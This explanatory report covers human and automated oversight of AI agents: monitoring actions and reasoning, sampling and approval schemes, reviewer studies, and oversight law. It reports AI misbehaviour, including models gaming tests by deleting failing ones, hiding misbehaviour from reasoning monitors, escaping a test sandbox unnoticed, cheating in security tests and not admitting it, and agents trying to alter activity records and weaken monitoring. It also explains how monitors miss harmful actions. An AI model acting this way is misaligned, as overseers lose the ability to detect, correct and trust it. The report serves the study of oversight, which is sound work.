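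The estimates already assume the best number of oversight stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which, if it passes, checks a stronger one still. Each stage is easier than having the first model check the strongest one directly, but every stage has to succeed. Four stages that each work 90% of the time all succeed only 66% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that extra stages help most when the Guard has the advantage over a Houdini of equal ability, and that a single stage is usually best when the Houdini has the advantage.

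These percentages are poor guides to the risk from current systems. The models were from 2025 or earlier and were prompted to play their parts. The estimates come from lines fitted to the models' ratings and assume that neither side's skill levels off. Even the strongest Houdinis barely won half their games of Backdoor Code against the weakest Guards, and they did better than weaker Houdinis mainly because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better. The 10% figure therefore describes a contest well beyond those the researchers observed. The more useful finding is that the outcome depends heavily on the task, so a method that works for judging arguments may fail for finding backdoors.

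Engels and colleagues also point out that even a small risk of failure adds up if developers have to repeat the process. Suppose each new generation of models has a 5% chance of escaping oversight, and any escape is permanent. The chance that developers are still in control after *n* generations is 0.95^*n*, which falls below half at the 14th generation.

### Monitors that read actions and reasoning

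Critics and debates mostly deal with finished work, while a monitor follows an agent as it works. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests that fail. A monitor that reads actions would see the command to delete them. A monitor that reads the agent's chain of thought might see a sentence like "the quickest way is to remove these tests" before the agent deletes them.

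*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, lists two other things that overseers can examine: the messages that agents send each other, and a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered monitoring system. Probes read the activations, an AI reviewer and an investigating agent examine suspicious behaviour, and a further layer automates the investigation before people respond.

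Layered monitoring is useful because harmful actions are rare. Suppose 100 of a million actions are harmful, and a quick monitor catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It produces about 10,000 false alarms, far too many for a small team. If a slower AI reviewer then dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, people receive about 180 alarms, 81 of them real. But the reviewer checks only what the quick monitor flagged, so it can't catch the ten harmful actions the monitor missed, and it wrongly dismisses nine more. Layers like these save people time but miss more harmful actions than the quick monitor would alone. Two monitors that both read everything would miss fewer, provided they didn't tend to miss the same ones.

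Developers also have to avoid teaching models to hide misbehaviour from monitors. If a developer penalises a model in training whenever a monitor flags its written reasoning, the model may learn to misbehave without mentioning it in that reasoning.

### How far people can rely on monitors now

Reading a model's reasoning works best as a check when the model has to write that reasoning down to solve the problem. A person who can't multiply two long numbers in her head has to write out her working, and models have been in a similar position with hard problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes the chance to read this reasoning as an imperfect opportunity for safety that might not last.

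Monitoring models' written reasoning seemed a secure check in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning. By September, OpenAI's own tests, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, showed that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contained less evidence of its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the change to how developers build models. Better initial training and some design changes let models solve more problems without writing anything down, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give them more control over what they write. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect indicators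 of how easily reasoning can be monitored, but they expect monitoring to become harder as models improve.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported similar trends in its pre-release tests of new models. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at following instructions to leave a subject out of their reasoning, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

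AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor did catch nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The tested version of Mythos 5.2 lacked its usual safeguards, and a monitor that could also read its reasoning might have caught more escapes.

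Test results may not carry over to ordinary use, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored.

Even a model that doesn't try to hide its reasoning may not reveal what it is doing. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes an AISI study of cybersecurity tests in which models broke the rules. In 40% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action. AISI also found that, when asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but a supervisor who relied on their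 answers would still have missed the violation.

There is also evidence that monitors work. OpenAI's agents have tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of the company's internal systems, and their reasoning showed this openly. METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its own reasoning. AISI's May report, which drew on interviews with 25 experts, concluded that current methods of oversight largely work for current systems, though it identified more than twenty ways they could deteriorate. Jordan Taylor, who worked on AISI's research, said at the time that, in his personal view, people can usually catch models that deliberately do bad things, but conditions may be unusually easy. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some of the properties monitors depend on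 were weakening "faster than we anticipated". Outside tests of companies' internal monitors, including those described in AISI's *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors*, have found gaps.

For now, monitors are most reliable when misbehaviour is hard to disguise or takes a long chain of reasoning, and less reliable against short, simple actions that a model can plan without writing anything down. AISI sees no sign that this trend will reverse by itself.

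The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether monitoring models' actions would be enough if their reasoning became unreadable, even with safeguards that block or undo suspicious steps. They also disagreed about whether developers will switch to designs in which models reason entirely in internal numbers instead of text, which would remove one of overseers' best sources of evidence. Developers can still decide against such designs and measure how easy each new model is to monitor. AISI warns that many of the relevant properties are not routinely tracked, so people could lose some of their ability to oversee AI without noticing.

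## Choosing what people look at: samples, approvals and shared responsibility

AI monitors can read everything agents do, but people can look at only a small part of it. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a week, and its reviewers have 84 hours to check them. At five minutes per action, they can check about 1,000. They could pick the 1,000 at random, let software pick the most suspicious ones, or require agents to get approval before taking certain kinds of action.

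### Random samples

Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly chosen items and find no faults. If 1% of all items were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three:

upper limit on the fault rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of items checked

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how people who monitor the safety of medicines use the same rule when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. Seeing no cases doesn't mean the risk is zero. If an AI system took a million actions, a fault rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 faults. To lower the upper limit on the fault rate to one in a million, reviewers would need to check three million items without finding a fault.

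The rule also applies to each part of a sample separately, so if only 30 of the 300 items were contracts, the fault rate for contracts could be as high as 10%. The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they notice only half, the limit for the whole sample doubles to 2%. If they notice 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused, the limit rises to about 7%.

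A sample can also miss the particular item that matters. If reviewers check 1% of all items, the chance that they see at least one of *k* bad ones is

1 − 0.99^*k*

If reviewers check a random 1% of items, they have a 63% chance of seeing at least one bad item when there are 100, but only a 1% chance when there is one. Sampling therefore suits faults that are fairly common, do limited harm each time and can be corrected later, such as a wrong price in letters to customers. Copies of a model often repeat the same mistake, so finding one bad letter can lead reviewers to the others. Sampling is nearly useless against a rare, severe fault, such as a single command that wipes a database.

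### Flagging suspicious actions

Suppose ten of the million actions are harmful, and a screening program catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It flags about 1,010 actions, of which only ten are harmful. Checking them takes the reviewers' whole 84 hours, but that is a much better use of their time than checking a random sample of 1,000 actions, which would have only a 1% chance of including any of the ten.

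Real screens do worse than this. According to March 2026 figures in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the software that checks the company's coding agent wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in ordinary use and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. At those rates, it would flag about 4,000 false alarms and eight real cases among the million actions, which would take 334 hours to review. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

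In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not asked the agent to overwrite the project's history.

Like other layered monitors, Anthropic's software has a quick first stage. On its own, this stage missed 6.6% of the 52 cases and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. People would need about 7,000 hours to check those flags for every million actions. Instead, a slower second stage re-examines them, and the software sends most of the actions that are still blocked back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the job.

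Some evidence suggests that concentrating people's attention helps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an experiment by Kale and colleagues (2025) in which sending people only the flagged cases raised the detection rate by about 15% compared with blanket oversight. The experiment involved agents that misbehaved covertly, and it allowed a false alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a million harmless actions would produce 10,000 false alarms.

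Reviewers also need to check some actions the screen did not flag, or they will never learn what it misses. Missed cases are rare, so a random sample would probably contain too few of them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends deliberately including the kinds of cases where the screen is likely to fail, then weighting the results to match the real mix of actions. If the company spends ten of its 84 hours on this, it can check 120 unflagged actions, but it will leave 120 flags unread unless it makes the screen less sensitive.

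### Sorting actions by risk

Coding agents usually sort actions into those they may take automatically, those that need approval and those that are forbidden. OpenAI's agent Codex does this with a sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically do, and an approval policy, which determines when it has to ask.

In auto mode, Anthropic's Claude Code can read files, search them, and edit those inside the user's project without a check. The edits are allowed because the user can review and reverse them. The screening software checks most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages. Anthropic designed it never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

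Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Asked to go outside it, and a reviewing agent approved | 713 |
| Reviewing agent refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewing agent refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

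Without the reviewing agent, the user would have had to answer 720 requests instead of three. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as changing who reviews the requests, without widening Codex's permissions. But the user then depends on the reviewing agent's judgement. In artificial test cases where Codex overstepped its task, the reviewing agent refused 90.3% of the actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewing agent doesn't check its actions.

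Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in March 2026, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of Claude's plans. Users see fewer plans than commands, and a plan describes in words what the agent intends to do, so they may well read plans more carefully. Many of the rejections were probably about design rather than danger. Even so, the difference suggests that asking about plans is a better use of people's attention, provided that something else checks the commands, because an agent can carry out a sensible plan with a destructive command.

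Users also remove approval requests themselves. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Anthropic compared sessions that its safety systems had already flagged for review. In 6.3% of those with manual approval, the agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and people who choose auto mode may use the agent for different work, so auto mode itself may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

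An organisation may want to stop requiring approval for an action once the agent has a good record. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises keeping a separate record for each kind of action, because hundreds of successful service restarts don't show that the agent can safely change passwords. The record should also include the corrections people made. If a reviewer fixes every database query before approving it, the approval rate is 100% even though every query the agent wrote was wrong.

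By the rule of three, an agent that has done 300 restarts without a failure could still have a failure rate of 1%. That may be acceptable for a restart, which someone can repeat, but not for deleting a company's only backup. Some actions should therefore always need a person's approval, however good the agent's record is.

### What people catch when they do look

Choosing the right items to review helps only if reviewers can find what is wrong with them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and records its steps with summaries and screenshots.

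In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Participants found the record long and repetitive. Several had doubts about what the agent was doing but decided not to check.

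The second study tested three ways to summarise the record of a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks also differed between summaries, which may explain some of the difference in results. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

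For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, four with the ordinary record and four with the new display. They had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
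| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published. The new display's small lead in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected when using the ordinary record. The display didn't help people recognise more wrong answers, and it made them more confident when they were mistaken. The green ticks may have contributed, because one appeared whenever the agent claimed to have met a requirement, even if the claim was wrong. The study had only 12 participants, too few to rule out a real benefit or a real loss.

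Participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed mistakes elsewhere. A better display might direct them to what the agent assumed or couldn't find. Another approach is to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2021 experiment with 199 people in which this reduced overreliance, while explanations did not. The most effective versions were also the least popular. A company that chooses its review tools by user satisfaction could therefore reject the ones that work best.

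### Dividing a result among specialists

When a result draws on several fields, there may be no reviewer who can judge all of it. A cardiologist who can't identify a patient's disease may still be able to rule out heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such partial judgements.

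Suppose each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialist. The researchers send every question to one specialist chosen at random, who says only whether the answer in their own field is right. Among the questions where the specialist says no, let *q* be the share on which the AI avoided the answer that the specialist ruled out. Then

estimated accuracy = (*K* − 1) × *q* − (*K* − 2)

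With four possible answers and a *q* of 95%, the AI's estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85%. An AI that guessed at random would avoid the ruled-out answer 75% of the time, and the formula correctly gives its accuracy as 25%.

Ruling out one answer provides less information than knowing the right one, so at 85% accuracy the method needs about 3.4 times as many judgements for the same precision. With ten possible answers, it needs 10.4 times as many. The method also relies on specialists ruling out answers correctly. It shows how often the AI is right across many questions, so it can't certify one patient's diagnosis.

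Most work doesn't come as multiple-choice questions, but a manager can still divide it by field. Suppose an AI system designs a program that calculates drug doses. A pharmacologist confirms that the formula is correct for a weight in kilograms, a programmer confirms that the code passes the weight from the form to the formula, and a designer confirms that the form is clear. But the form asks for pounds, so patients get 2.2 times the right dose even though the work each specialist approved was sound.

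Somebody therefore has to review how the parts fit together. Four parts form six pairs that could conflict, and ten parts form 45, so the reviewer needs help finding where to look. Each specialist can write down what they assumed about the other parts, such as "weight arrives in kilograms". The reviewer then checks each assumption against the part it concerns and tests the whole program with data from a patient whose correct dose is known. The reviewer doesn't need to be an expert in every field, but does need dedicated time and the authority to send work back.

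Some conflicts involve the safeguards themselves. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a recovery procedure that would be needed if certain login details were stolen, but that depends on those same details. The procedure passes its test, so someone who tests only the procedure would not notice the conflict.

### Who answers for a fault?

When people check only some of the work, the organisation has to decide in advance who is responsible for the rest. It can make someone responsible for each item, for a batch of items or for the whole system.

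| Responsibility for | What the person decides | What the person answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Each item | Whether this item goes ahead | A fault they had the time and information to find |
| A batch | How many items to check, and how many faults are acceptable | The faults that reach people, and tracing and correcting them |
| The whole system | What agents may do, how screens work and how many reviewers there are | Faults due to weak limits, poor screens or too little time for review |

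Requiring a person to approve each item makes sense for rare, serious actions. When there are too many items to review properly, it leads to the responsibility vacuum, in which a named person has approved something that nobody understood. Managers who give a reviewer 12 minutes for a check that takes 30 should be held responsible for what she misses.

Batch ownership reflects more accurately what people have read. Suppose a bank's AI system writes 10,000 letters a day, and the owner of the batch holds them back until she has checked 300. If she finds no faults, up to about 100 of the letters could still be wrong. She can take responsibility for accepting that rate, and for finding and correcting the faulty letters when a customer complains, though not for having read every letter. The items in a batch have to be alike, because checking routine letters doesn't help her much in judging how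 many loan refusals are faulty. She also needs fresh evidence when the bank starts using a new version of the model.

Most of an agent's actions go ahead without anyone looking at them, and the owner of the whole system remains responsible for these. The owner also has to prevent gaps between batches and between specialists. The danger is that the named owner is a senior manager who knows too little about the system to change it.

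Whichever arrangement an organisation chooses, it should give responsibility to people who can affect the outcome. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, they need authority, access to information, suitable tools and enough time. If the engineer on call lacks any of these, the organisation should provide it or make somebody else responsible. The evidence for this advice is mostly conceptual, but a 2022 comparison of 41 government policies on human oversight, which the book cites, concluded that people generally could not do the oversight the policies required.

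An organisation can find out whether its approvers have any control by having one of them refuse an action in a safe test environment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a queue its author built for decisions that only a person was allowed to make. An audit later found that when a required component was missing, some scripts carried out their actions without waiting for approval.

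## Laws and official commitments that require human oversight

Most organisations still decide for themselves who checks an AI system's work and how closely. The European Union has gone furthest towards making that decision for them. Article 14 of its AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which fall into two groups. The first is the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The second is AI inside products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. An agent that writes ordinary business software or pop songs would normally be in neither group.

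### What Article 14 asks for

The first duty falls on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. It can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it), or do both. "As appropriate and proportionate", the system must enable its overseers to:

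- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

This list covers seeing, understanding, judging and intervening, but not time. Suppose a recruiter oversees a system that ranks 3,000 job applicants a day. She is trained, can override any ranking, and has a stop button on her screen. If she spends seven hours a day on nothing else, she has 8.4 seconds for each applicant. The best argument that this arrangement breaks the law rests on the word "effectively", but a regulator or court would have to decide what the word means.

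The item on automation bias is also weaker than it looks because it calls only for awareness of the bias, not protection against it. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken a course on evaluating AI output and still did worse when the recommendations were faulty.

Remote biometric identification, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd, is the only use for which Article 14 sets a minimum number of people per decision. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify it. If a stadium's cameras produce 60 possible matches with banned fans in a day, and each check takes five minutes, the second check raises the total checking time from five hours to ten. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

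### When the duties begin

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. For AI inside regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

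The delay gives Europe's standards committee time to publish standards that explain how providers can comply. Providers and deployers already have to support their staff's "AI literacy", so the law requires some training for overseers before the oversight rules apply.

### Could a law limit one overseer's workload?

Article 14 sets no maximum number of decisions per overseer and no minimum time for each, and the standards that might have done so were still unpublished when the EU agreed the delay. Medicine offers a precedent in US federal rules, which limit a laboratory technician to 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, or 4.8 minutes a slide. The laboratory must also recheck at least 10% of the cases that technicians call normal and set each technician's personal limit based on their performance.

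A limit like this is practical because the slides are alike. A limit for AI output in general would be much harder to write, since a short answer can take longer to check than a long one. But for a narrow job, such as reviewing loan refusals, a regulator could measure how accuracy falls as reviewers speed up and base a limit on the results. Governments can also restrict the output itself, as market circuit breakers restrict trading.

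*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa as countries with similar but less specific oversight rules. Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) is more concrete. It sorts decisions by federal departments into four levels according to their likely impact. A system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. This reserves people's time for the decisions that matter most, though a person could still make each of those decisions in a few seconds.

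### The White House accord

The United States has no federal law like Article 14. It does have a one-page pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", meaning it isn't legally binding. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

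Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four layers of control that each company promised. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in particular to make sure they don't hack into systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and so does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

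The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on some with the administration. (Elon Musk had signed the accord for xAI.) By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on boards is less firm, as the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

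The accord calls for companies to find out whether their monitoring works, not for people to approve what models do. This is a more realistic aim when tens of thousands of agents are running at once. But a company could hire an auditor in December, give it very little access, and still meet the deadline. Companies also choose their own auditors, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

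### Bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill with sponsors from both parties, would make outside checks a legal requirement. A July summary from Rep. Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), describes penalties for developers of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill would also require a yearly report to Congress on whether the organisations that verify AI companies' work are independent of the industry. The Secretary of Commerce could impose emergency restrictions on a developer when there is an imminent risk of catastrophe. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

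Senators were negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The talks had stalled by the end of September. Semafor's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) quotes Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, as saying that any committee vote would have to wait until the "lame duck" session after the November election.

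Democrats made two more proposals on 7 October. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, published a framework that includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A House draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

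### Ben Green's criticism

Rules that require human oversight may do harm if people can't carry it out. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compares 41 such policies and argues that people generally can't do the oversight they require. As a result, he argues, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial systems without fixing them.

Suppose a city wants to buy software that flags welfare claims as fraudulent, and critics object that it is often wrong. Officials reply that a caseworker will review every flag. This promise makes the software easier to adopt, and the city buys it. If the caseworker has two minutes per claim, she will miss many of the errors, so the promise doesn't make the software any safer. When a family wrongly loses its benefits, she gets the blame for a problem that the vendor and the officials created.

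Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as intended. The public would then review and approve this case before the agency could use the algorithm. This process also takes effort, but only once for each system rather than for every decision.

Green objects to relying on human oversight without evidence that it works. One reply is that Article 14 adds oversight to the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, so a provider can't legally offer a human reviewer in place of an accurate system. Another is that someone who has wrongly lost her benefits needs a person with the power to restore them, even if reviewers miss most errors the first time. Neither reply really conflicts with Green's objection. A third is that reviewers do sometimes catch the errors that matter, a claim that experiments and records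 can test.

### Does human review improve decisions?

An ideal study would compare similar agencies with and without a legal duty to review. The closest evidence comes from places where officials see an algorithm's recommendation and can overrule it.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania where software gave each case a risk score. A technical fault had made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. They had information that the score left out, including what the caller told them.

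In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of the American bail judges they studied made less accurate decisions than the algorithm when they overruled it. For most of those judges, overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were more accurate than the algorithm.

The two results fit together if you count both the errors that a reviewer fixes and the correct decisions that she spoils. Review makes decisions more accurate only if

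*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *d*

where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *d* is the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly changes. Take a reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and spoils 4% of correct decisions. If the system makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, she fixes 20 of them and introduces 38 new ones. If the system breaks down and makes 200 errors, she fixes 80 and introduces 32.

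So a reviewer who gets in the way on an ordinary day can be valuable when something goes wrong. As the system improves, her interventions also become less useful on average, unless she becomes more selective. The formula counts all errors equally, though, and preventing a few terrible mistakes may be worth causing many small ones. A rule that lets her stop a decision but requires a reason and a second opinion before she replaces it might keep most of the benefit.

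### Three ways to write the law

Legislators can require a person to check an AI system's output, require an organisation to show that its checking works, or make someone pay for any harm regardless of who did the checking. Each option assumes something different about how much reviewers can check.

| Legal design | What it assumes about review capacity | How an organisation can satisfy it without good oversight |
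|---|---|---|
| A person must check | There is enough for every item | Give each item less time |
| The organisation must show that the check works | Someone can measure it, and the result stays valid | Pass a test that is easier than the real work |
| Liability for the outcome | Organisations will pay for enough if they bear the cost of harm | Rely on victims not suing |

Suppose a lender's AI system makes 2,400 loan decisions a day and a proper check takes ten minutes. The lender has 20 reviewers, who each spend six hours a day checking. It would need 67 to check every decision.

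Under a **duty to have a person check**, the lender can give each decision three minutes and truthfully report that a person reviewed all of them. The duty works where volumes are low, or where the law also sets the review time or the number of reviewers. Otherwise it tends to produce approvals that nobody had time to think about. Canada's rule for its two higher levels imposes this kind of duty.

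Under a **duty to show that the check works**, the lender might have to plant errors in the queue and prove that its process catches 80% of them. If reviewers spending three minutes on each case catch only 40%, the lender has to hire more people, build better tools or make fewer decisions by AI. The law can leave that choice to the lender. Green's proposal follows this approach, the rechecking of smear slides already does, and Article 14 could come close to it if regulators take the word "effectively" seriously.

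Compliance with oversight requirements is hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts checklists, which are simple but may not reveal whether oversight works, with experiments on real overseers, which are expensive and depend on the setting. An inspector can confirm in a minute that a stop button exists, but needs a realistic trial to find out whether a tired reviewer would press it. A lender, for example, would need a new trial after changing its model or doubling the number of decisions.

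Under **liability for the outcome**, the lender decides how much to check and pays when a bad decision harms someone. This makes use of what the lender knows about its own system and doesn't reward pointless approvals. But an applicant who is refused may never learn that the AI made a mistake, let alone prove it. The House draft that would make it easier to sue is meant to reduce this problem. If the lender can escape liability by showing that it took reasonable care, its lawyers will point to the reviewer's signature, and the rule turns back into a duty to have a person check. Strict liability, which applies however careful the lender was, avoids this.

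Liability is least useful against the largest harms. A company can't pay more than it owns, so beyond that point a worse disaster costs it nothing extra, and nobody can sue after a catastrophe that destroys the courts. To prevent harm on that scale, a government has to be able to intervene beforehand, as the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act would allow. Officials would also need enough review capacity of their own to recognise the danger in time.
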